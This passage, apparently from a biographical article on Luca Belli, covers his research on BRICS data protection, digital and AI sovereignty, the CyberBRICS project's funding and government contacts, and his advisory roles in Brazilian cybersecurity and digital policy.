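The common European models also weaken the argument in another way. Belli and Doneda noted that most of the shared principles appear in virtually all data protection laws, so the five countries may resemble Argentina or Japan as much as each other. Borrowing within the group would support the argument better. Russia's local storage rule came before those of China and India. In 2021 an Indian parliamentary committee also proposed protecting dead people's data, months after China had done so. Belli and Doneda considered the Chinese influence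 "evident", though the timing alone does not prove it.

Belli and Doneda also identified rules that other countries might copy. China requires big platforms to set up supervisory boards with outside members, and South Africa protects the data of companies as well as people. Brazil has a 23-member advisory council with seats for business, unions, researchers and civil society. They explicitly excluded how governments misuse data, an important issue in countries where the regulator answers to the government.

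They ended by proposing a BRICS framework on data protection, which the group's existing working group on the security of information technology would draft. The successor volume is *Personal Data Architectures in the BRICS Countries*, edited by Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar. The bookseller Wildy dates the Oxford University Press e-book to December 2025, and CyberBRICS offers preprints of all seven chapters. This book is more practical. According to a summary in The Living Library, it proposes model contractual clauses for moving data between the countries and a common BRICS position on data protection. Such clauses would save the online shop some legal work, but a contract cannot override a law that requires local storage.

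### Seven meanings of digital sovereignty

Belli and Magalhães define digital sovereignty as a capacity to understand, develop and effectively regulate digital technologies, so as to keep control over them. In law, sovereignty usually means a state's supreme authority over its territory and its independence from other states. Belli and Magalhães focus on capacity because a government may have full legal authority at home and still depend on a few foreign companies for its cloud storage, payments and social media.

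Their favourite Brazilian example is Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank launched in 2020. Before Pix, they wrote, Visa and Mastercard handled all consumer digital payments in Brazil and the data these payments produced. The central bank built an alternative instead of regulating the two companies more strictly.

Jiang and Belli (2024), in *Contesting Digital Sovereignty*, took a broader view. Their chapter introduces *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, the book they edited for Cambridge University Press. They did not want to assume that only a state can be sovereign, so they asked who has power over digital infrastructure, data, services and protocols, and for what purpose. Building on an earlier list of five meanings by Couture and Toupin, they separated seven:

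| Kind of digital sovereignty | Who claims control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | A national government | China's Great Firewall, which filters foreign content |
| Supranational | A group of states | The EU, through the GDPR |
| Network | Internet users and engineers, free from states | John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of cyberspace's independence |
| Corporate | Technology companies | Platforms that write and enforce their own terms of service |
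| Personal | An individual | A Chinese professor who sued a wildlife park over facial recognition |
| Postcolonial | Formerly colonised countries and indigenous peoples | Indigenous Australians' claims to their own data |
| Commons | A community | Community networks and free software |

Several of these kinds continue Belli's earlier work. The corporate kind rests on his argument that platforms act as lawmakers, police and judges, and the commons kind includes the community networks he had promoted since 2015. In the book's conclusion, *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS*, Belli and Jiang also borrowed the political scientist Susan Strange's idea of structural power. They compared it to designing a labyrinth, where whoever places the walls and doors controls where everyone else can go. Belli had said much the same about technical standards in his thesis.

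The list is useful because people who use the same word often want opposite things. Barlow wanted governments to keep out of cyberspace, while the Chinese government uses "internet sovereignty" to justify controlling it. The kinds can also conflict within a single country. The Chinese professor won $158 and a court order for the park to delete his data, even though the Chinese state runs extensive surveillance itself.

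But "digital sovereignty" has so many meanings that almost any digital policy can qualify. Jiang and Belli acknowledged that neither India nor Brazil calls its payment system a sovereignty project, and that official BRICS documents never explicitly mention digital sovereignty. So the term partly reflects the researchers' own interpretation of what these governments are doing.

### Sovereignty as cover for censorship

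Critics worry that governments can use the language of sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance whom Jiang and Belli cite, argued in 2019 that states cannot assert sovereignty over cyberspace and that it should remain a global commons with non-state governance. Anja Kovacs and Nayantara Ranganathan, writing about India that same year, warned that rules on local data storage may simply move power from foreign technology companies to domestic elites. Kovacs is listed among the project's associated scholars.

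Jiang and Belli conceded much of this. They wrote that BRICS measures for online safety and cybersecurity can often look like pretexts for surveillance and censorship, and gave examples from Russia and China and from Brazil and India under recent governments. They replied to Mueller that leaving the internet to private bodies and companies also favours powerful states, above all the United States. They objected to dividing the world into democracies and authoritarian states on this question, since Snowden had shown the extent of Western surveillance.

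The point about American power is a fair reply to Mueller. The point about Western surveillance is weaker, because it doesn't help a Russian or Chinese user whose own government reads their messages. Belli and Jiang handled this better in their conclusion, where they noted that very similar policies may protect a nation from cyberattacks or put it under surveillance. They proposed judging each policy by its effect on "the rights and agency of others". By this standard, Pix does well and the Great Firewall does badly.

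The researchers describe their approach as agnostic: they do not assume that digital sovereignty is good or bad. Belli's own conclusions are more favorable. In *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, a post for the publisher, Belli (2024) warned of authoritarian motives and called Russia's approach costly, but also wrote that the BRICS countries were "paving the way for more equitable and diverse digital governance models". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Russian and Chinese cases in his own summary.

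Three anonymous reviewers commented on the Cambridge manuscript before publication. No independent published assessment of the book or the whole project has been found, so most of the evidence about their quality comes from the people who produced them.

### Funders and official contacts

Belli and Magalhães disclosed that the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and FGV have supported CyberBRICS since 2018. CTS-FGV paid most of the cost of making the Cambridge book free to read, with money from Open Society and Ford. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte and the University of Salzburg covered the rest. The editors did not give the amounts.

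The project has also worked with governments, most notably China's. On 10 December 2019, FGV and CyberBRICS held a seminar in Rio with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and personal data, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. CyberBRICS's *China-Brazil Internet Governance Seminar* reported that the Chinese vice minister, Sheng Ronghua, hoped the two countries would develop technologies such as 5G together. Doneda spoke about Brazil's data protection law, and Demi Getschko of NIC.br spoke about the country's multistakeholder model of internet governance. Belli presented the forthcoming cybersecurity book, which he called an essential step towards making the countries' policies compatible.

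In May 2020 Belli sent the Chinese academy a draft, *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2020), for the publications of that year's World Internet Conference. According to CyberBRICS, the team attended the 2022 conference in Wuzhen and announced two papers for its report. Jiang and Belli describe the conference as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to promote China's position on sovereignty.

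The agenda in Belli's *Webcast CyberBRICS* lists a Chinese consul and the acting head of Russia's diplomatic mission in Brazil among the opening speakers at a discussion of 5G. A cybersecurity adviser from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, was a guest at the webinar where the fellows were to report.

These contacts give the researchers access to policymakers, but they also give Chinese officials a respected academic platform. Belli still published criticism. In 2022, he and Doneda wrote that scholars saw the Russian and Chinese regulators' lack of independence as a core reason those countries' protections fell short of those in systems with independent regulators. Jiang and Belli later wrote that Huawei's projects abroad may create new forms of digital dependence.

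### Five countries, then eleven

Whether these countries belong in one study is also debatable. Jiang and Belli cited the media scholar Colin Sparks on the group's weak cohesion. By their figures, China's economy in 2022 was about 45 times the size of South Africa's, and Russia's income per person was more than six times India's. The members also quarrel. India, for example, banned dozens of Chinese apps after a border clash. Russia's place in the Global South is doubtful as well.

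The editors replied that the five countries share a wish to depend less on American technology, and that their differences make the comparison more informative. Russia shows the drawbacks of isolation, for example, while South Africa combines Chinese equipment, American platforms and its own data protection law, as many other countries increasingly do. Belli and Magalhães used these differences to argue that political stability matters, writing that China, Russia and India had pursued digital sovereignty consistently, whereas policy in Brazil and South Africa changed with the government.

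This is a good reason to compare the five countries, but there is less evidence that they can act together. Their leaders set up a working group on information technology in 2015 and called for legal frameworks of cooperation in 2021. However, Jiang and Belli acknowledged that the countries had not yet reached concrete agreements in many areas, including data protection and e-commerce.

Enlargement has made the group still more varied. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates have joined, and according to the library record for *Personal data architectures in the BRICS countries* (Belli and Gaspar, 2025), there are six new members and nine partner countries. The project has followed the enlargement mainly through events. In November 2022, CyberBRICS reported on a forum in Rio on digital competition that was open to the competition authorities of Argentina, Egypt, Kazakhstan and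 Uzbekistan, countries that were then candidates to join. During Brazil's BRICS presidency in 2025, it publicised an online seminar on the data economy, streamed on a Brazilian ministry's channel.

The books still compare the original five BRICS countries, which are now fewer than half of the group's eleven members. *SmartBRICS*, a Springer volume on internet access and digital public services, compares the same five. Its chapter on Brazil's public services is *Brazil* (Belli and Magalhães, 2026).

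## Work on artificial intelligence and advisory posts, 2023–2026

In 2023 Belli extended his work on digital sovereignty to artificial intelligence, again through an IGF coalition. That April, CTS-FGV hosted the Data Governance School LatAm, where participants agreed that no existing forum was suited to debating data and AI policy in the Global South and proposed the Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance Coalition (DAIG). The IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)* lists Belli and Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, as the coalition's two global chairs.

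The coalition has coordinators for Africa, Asia and both Americas, but 15 of the 30 people on the IGF's list are listed under Brazil. Seven of the 11 academics, including Belli, are affiliated with CTS-FGV or CyberBRICS. The other members include data protection officials from Brazil and Mexico and two Meta employees.

### The coalition's reports

In 2023, Belli circulated the coalition's first call for papers, titled "AI Transparency and Accountability". The report came out at the IGF in Kyoto that October, with "sovereignty" added to the title, as *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*. Its contributors argue that most AI rules come from the Global North and often ignore the needs of people elsewhere. Springer later published an updated edition, the only publication listed in DAIG's activity report for 2025.

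The second report, *AI from the Global Majority*, came out at the 2024 IGF. "Global Majority" is a name for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. According to DAIG, speakers at the launch criticised the opacity of AI in Chinese courts and gaps in Russian regulation. They also complained that poorer regions bear too much of the burden AI places on workers and the environment. Their proposals included a governance agreement modelled on the Paris climate accord.

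Belli (2026) announced the Springer edition in *New book* on 20 April 2026. The edition has 25 chapters, on topics ranging from South African AI law to legal language models in Chinese courts, and includes case studies from 16 countries. Belli and Gaspar's (2026) summary in *AI From the Global Majority* emphasises how AI can deepen social inequality, for instance through exploited labour in its supply chains.

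These books are produced quickly. In the call for the 2024 report, DAIG required everyone who submitted a paper to review another submission within ten days. This process gets many new authors into print, but it is a weaker check than outside review because the reviewers were also hoping to appear in the same volume.

### What "safety" covers

The coalition's next subject is AI safety. On 18 July 2025 CTS-FGV held a one-day meeting, "AI Safety from the Global Majority", alongside CPDP LatAm, the data protection conference that Belli directs. FGV said the meeting would challenge "Western-centric assumptions" about AI safety. The programme included workshops on what safety means at iFood, a food delivery company, and Mercado Livre, an online marketplace. Other sessions covered medicine, regulation, transparency in generative AI and systemic risk.

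Safety here mostly means limiting, through companies and regulators, the harm that deployed systems might do to customers, patients or citizens. No session title mentions the dangers that AI laboratories often discuss as safety issues, such as a model escaping human control. The systemic risk panel may have come closest to addressing them, since its speakers included a member of the cybersecurity committee and the dean of Argentina's defence faculty.

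The coalition then called for papers on "AI Safety and Security", with a deadline of 15 May 2026. There was no sign of the resulting report by early December. The coalition launched its first two reports at IGF meetings, so this one may appear at the next. CADE's *IGF 2026 opens call for session proposals for Nairobi meeting* gives the dates of that meeting as 14–18 December.

### Eight enablers

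Belli set out his own theory of AI sovereignty in a 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He defined this sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control, agency and self-determination over them. By 2025 he had replaced "muster" with "regulate", which brought the definition into line with the one he and Magalhães used for digital sovereignty.

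Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, wrote that he had coined the concept in 2023 and that American companies soon took it up. He cited web pages from early 2024 on which Nvidia and Oracle offered their products as a way to achieve sovereignty. This timing does not show that either company got the idea from him. On its 2024 page, as Belli quotes it, Nvidia dated its own programme for "sovereign AI capabilities" to 2019.

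Belli objects to the companies' version of AI sovereignty because buying equipment covers only part of what a country needs. He lists eight "Key AI Sovereignty Enablers" (KASE). In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), he kept the number at eight but reworded several of them.

| 2023 list, as restated in 2025 | September 2026 list | What Belli wants in 2026 |
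|---|---|---|
| Personal and non-personal data | Data | Good local datasets, with institutions to manage them in the public interest |
| Software and algorithmic models | Software and models | The ability to develop, adapt and deploy models |
| Computational capacity | Hardware and infrastructure | A strategic position in the supply chain, not full domestic production |
| Meaningful connectivity | Meaningful connectivity | Reliable, affordable and non-discriminatory internet access |
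| Electric power | Energy and mineral resources | Access to the resources that digital infrastructure needs |
| Digital literacy | Capable and resilient humanware | People who understand the technology and can shape it |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Protection from foreign interference and other attacks |
| AI-related risk management | AI safety frameworks | Robust, predictable models that meet domestic standards |

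The enablers depend on one another. A country could buy a supercomputer and still rely on foreign companies if nobody there could train a model on it, or if the power grid could not keep it running. On connectivity, Belli argued that zero rating, which he had opposed since 2015, also limits people's access to AI services.

Two of the changes go beyond wording. The energy entry now includes minerals, and the last entry now refers to "AI safety", the subject of the coalition's new call, instead of managing risk. Belli has also changed his advice on priorities. In 2025 he called all eight enablers "equally important" and warned that neglecting even one could leave the whole structure vulnerable. In 2026 he told governments to choose "strategic entry points" and concentrate their money there. The newer advice is more useful to a country that cannot afford all eight, although he does not say how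 to choose among them.

### Three pillars

The main addition in the 2026 article is three "pillars" that apply to every layer. The pillars describe the position a government should try to reach, and the enablers are what it needs to get there.

Belli puts agency first, by which he means a country's ability to make choices that matter while still depending on others. A country with agency can change suppliers, set conditions, adapt a system to local languages and help write international rules, even if it doesn't make its own chips.

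Interoperability, through shared standards and data formats, lets a ministry move its records and applications from one cloud company to another at a reasonable cost. Without it, the first supplier can raise prices or change its terms, and the ministry has to accept. Belli added that a right to switch is of little use without alternative suppliers, so governments also need industrial policy that helps them develop.

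Openness, the third pillar, lets more people build on existing code, models and infrastructure. Belli was also wary of it, because large companies can put open components into closed products and take most of the value while others bear the development costs. A country that downloads open models also remains dependent if it has nobody who can inspect or modify them. He therefore asked for "strategic openness", tied to public investment and rules against unfair competition.

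From the pillars Belli drew three questions for any project that calls itself sovereign:

- Will the country have more freedom to decide for itself?
- Will it be easier to change supplier?
- Will the technology stay open without exposing the country to new risks?

Belli gave "sovereign clouds" that depend on foreign companies as an example of branding that builds no real agency, along with "national" AI systems that run on models controlled from abroad. A government might buy a cloud whose servers stand in its own capital, while a foreign company owns the software and controls the updates. Keeping the data in the country may help with privacy law. But the government cannot run the service without the company, and moving elsewhere may be expensive, so the project fails the first two questions.

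### The case against AI sovereignty

Frontier AI requires advanced chips, very large data centres and a great deal of capital, and Belli accepted that most countries cannot be self-sufficient in it. Shreya Joshi, also writing for Carnegie, reached a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. If each government still builds its own computing centre and language model, many will pay for the same work and get something worse than they could have bought.

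Belli proposes that countries pool resources by buying computing power jointly, sharing research networks and datasets, and using development banks to help finance them. Each country would specialise in something within its reach, such as models for a particular field or AI for public services. This would reduce duplication, but it depends on governments trusting one another with expensive infrastructure. Belli concedes that unequal capabilities and geopolitical rivalry make such cooperation hard to sustain. In 2024, the BRICS countries, the group he knows best, still had no concrete agreement even on data protection.

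Sharing data centres also leaves countries dependent on foreign chips. Belli therefore recommended using several suppliers, so that no single government or company could easily use that dependence to apply political pressure. This works for cloud services and open models, where there are alternatives, but less well for the most advanced semiconductors, which he described as a tightly concentrated bottleneck.

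Some scholars whom Belli cites would drop the word "sovereignty" and aim for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand outside shocks. By 2026 his position was close to theirs. He described sovereignty as "agency under constraint" and called for managing dependence, not ending it. His version adds bargaining power and a say in the rules, which a country might want even when there are no shocks. He kept the word because he thought abandoning it would mean ignoring legitimate worries about control and who gets the profits.

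On the remaining charge, vagueness, Belli's three questions improve on earlier talk of sovereignty, since some projects would clearly fail them. But most projects would neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. Belli called for metrics and audits, but he didn't propose a way to measure lock-in or say how much agency is enough.

The questions also don't cover what a government does to its own people. *South–South Cooperation for AI Sovereignty*, a conference session, was due to discuss whether the concept can deal with democratic accountability, environmental damage and data extraction. A police force that builds its own facial recognition system on open code might pass all three of Belli's tests. The standard he and Jiang had proposed earlier, a policy's effect on "the rights and agency of others", would identify this problem, but Belli unfortunately did not include it in his tests.

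### The BRICS cases

In *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?*, Belli (2025) warned that governments may turn AI sovereignty projects into tools of security and control, as a study by Ignatov and Kerimi found in Russia. The paper introduced the second of two sets of articles on AI in the BRICS countries, which *The African Journal of Information and Communication* published in 2024 and 2025.

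His other 2025 article compares the five original BRICS members and draws largely on the same research. Russia puts security first, which gives the state control of strategic assets but may hold back civilian innovation. India has many digital entrepreneurs and widely used public systems for identity and payments, but its ministries have overlapping responsibilities and it depends on foreign computing power. South Africa bases its approach on constitutional rights and its data protection law. China combines strict rules on content, algorithms and data with heavy state support for research and computing centres.

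The article's treatment of China is its weakest part. Belli listed drawbacks for Brazil, Russia and India but none for China, writing that its model reduces dependence and "systemic vulnerabilities". He mentioned controls imposed in advance for political and social stability but did not discuss censorship. He wrote the article for the *Chinese Journal of Cyberspace* and presented it in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which he and Jiang had described as a platform for the Chinese regulator's position on sovereignty. The setting may explain the omission, though Belli had criticised China in print elsewhere.

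The BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio in July 2025. It put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and called for open-source cooperation and fair access to computing power. By Belli's account, it also committed members to respect each other's digital sovereignty, including the right to regulate AI according to national priorities. He and Jiang had found no explicit mention of the term "digital sovereignty" in earlier BRICS documents. Belli, who did not claim to have influenced the statement, praised it as a "unique consensus document" but said that researchers needed to check such words against reality.

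### Brazil's plan and its AI bill

Belli described Brazil's approach as development-oriented. The Brazilian AI Plan, which the government announced in 2024, combines ethical principles with investment in research infrastructure, computing power and training. It also uses government purchasing to encourage innovation. Of the eight enablers, the plan directly addresses computing and skills. Brazil was still working out its computing strategy, including incentives for regional cloud centres and a policy on semiconductors. Belli named financing and coordination as the main problems. He noted that the plan is not a law and that its success would depend on whether public institutions could carry it out.

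He applied the same test to legislation. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that places heavier duties on riskier systems, and the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025. Belli had criticised it in his 2023 Carnegie essay, drawing on Brazil's experience with its data protection law. In 2025 he wrote that risk-based regulation of AI is "necessary but not sufficient". Regulation can restrain harmful systems, but a country also needs engineers, computers and electricity to build better ones.

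### The cybersecurity committee

Belli also has a formal role in Brazilian policymaking as a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee. The Institutional Security Office's *Ordinance No. 6, of February 9, 2024* appointed him to one of the committee's three seats for scientific institutions. The post is unpaid. CyberBRICS's *Professor Luca Belli appointed member of the new Brazilian Cybersecurity Committee* gives the term as three years, which would end in February 2027.

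The committee can propose changes to the national cybersecurity policy, strategy and plan but cannot put them into effect. CyberBRICS wrote that Belli's earlier book on cybersecurity had suggested such a committee, that a government study quoted the book, and that the new policy "fully integrated" the suggestion. This claim of influence is more specific than most in his career, but it comes from his own project. Brazil had also used multistakeholder bodies for internet policy long before.

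At CNCiber's meeting on 17 December 2025, members discussed which body should become the national cybersecurity authority, according to the minutes (*Ata da 8ª Reunião Ordinária (RO-004-25)*). The FGV representative, probably Belli, since he holds the seat, supported Anatel, the telecoms regulator. He said he had originally preferred a new agency but had changed his mind over the past year because such an agency might take five years to become effective.

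Belli cited the data protection authority as a warning, calling its early years a "trauma" that Brazil must not repeat in cybersecurity. A business representative added that the authority still lacked the staff to write most of the rules the law required. Anatel already had money, staff and some experience of cybersecurity, and the FGV representative wanted to use the occasion to make the agency more independent.

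The Justice Ministry's representative objected that Anatel regulates a single sector, while cybersecurity involves 18. The 20 voting members, one of which was FGV, could recommend more than one option. They voted 18 to 2 to propose Anatel and 20 to 0 to propose a new agency. When they ranked the options, ten put a new agency first and eight, including FGV, put Anatel first. The committee agreed to send all the options to the government's foreign relations and defence chamber, along with a draft cybersecurity law that it had approved unanimously.

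Congress was working on its own cybersecurity bill, which had reached the Senate's science committee. The Senado Federal's *Resultado da 22ª Reunião Extraordinária Semipresencial da CCT* (2026) lists Belli among the speakers at the committee's meeting on 30 June 2026. The meeting was probably about this bill, since several other speakers also worked on cybersecurity.

In the same year, Belli, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) published a new book on the subject, *Governança e regulação da cibersegurança no Brasil*, which connected their work to the country's new cybersecurity strategy. Marcos Antonio Amaro dos Santos, the minister who had signed Belli's appointment, wrote the preface. This shows that he took the research seriously, but not that he followed its advice.

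### Two advisory councils

Belli's second Brazilian post is on the advisory council of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, which President Lula created by decree (Presidência da República, *Decreto nº 12.308, de 11 de dezembro de 2024*). The committee's main body has eight ministers, meets twice a year and advises the president on digital policy. The council advises the committee, not the president directly. This post is also unpaid.

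His biography at Tech Policy Press, a technology policy website, dates his appointment to July 2025. *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council* (Costa, 2025) likewise reports that the ordinance appointing members was dated 22 July. The council can review plans and programmes, help draft strategic guidelines, and maintain contact with researchers, companies and civil society. Its guidelines are meant to serve aims that include digital sovereignty.

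The same biography reports that in 2026 the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, invited Belli to join its Global Future Council on Data Frontiers. The Forum's councils bring experts together to exchange and publish ideas but have no authority over governments or companies.
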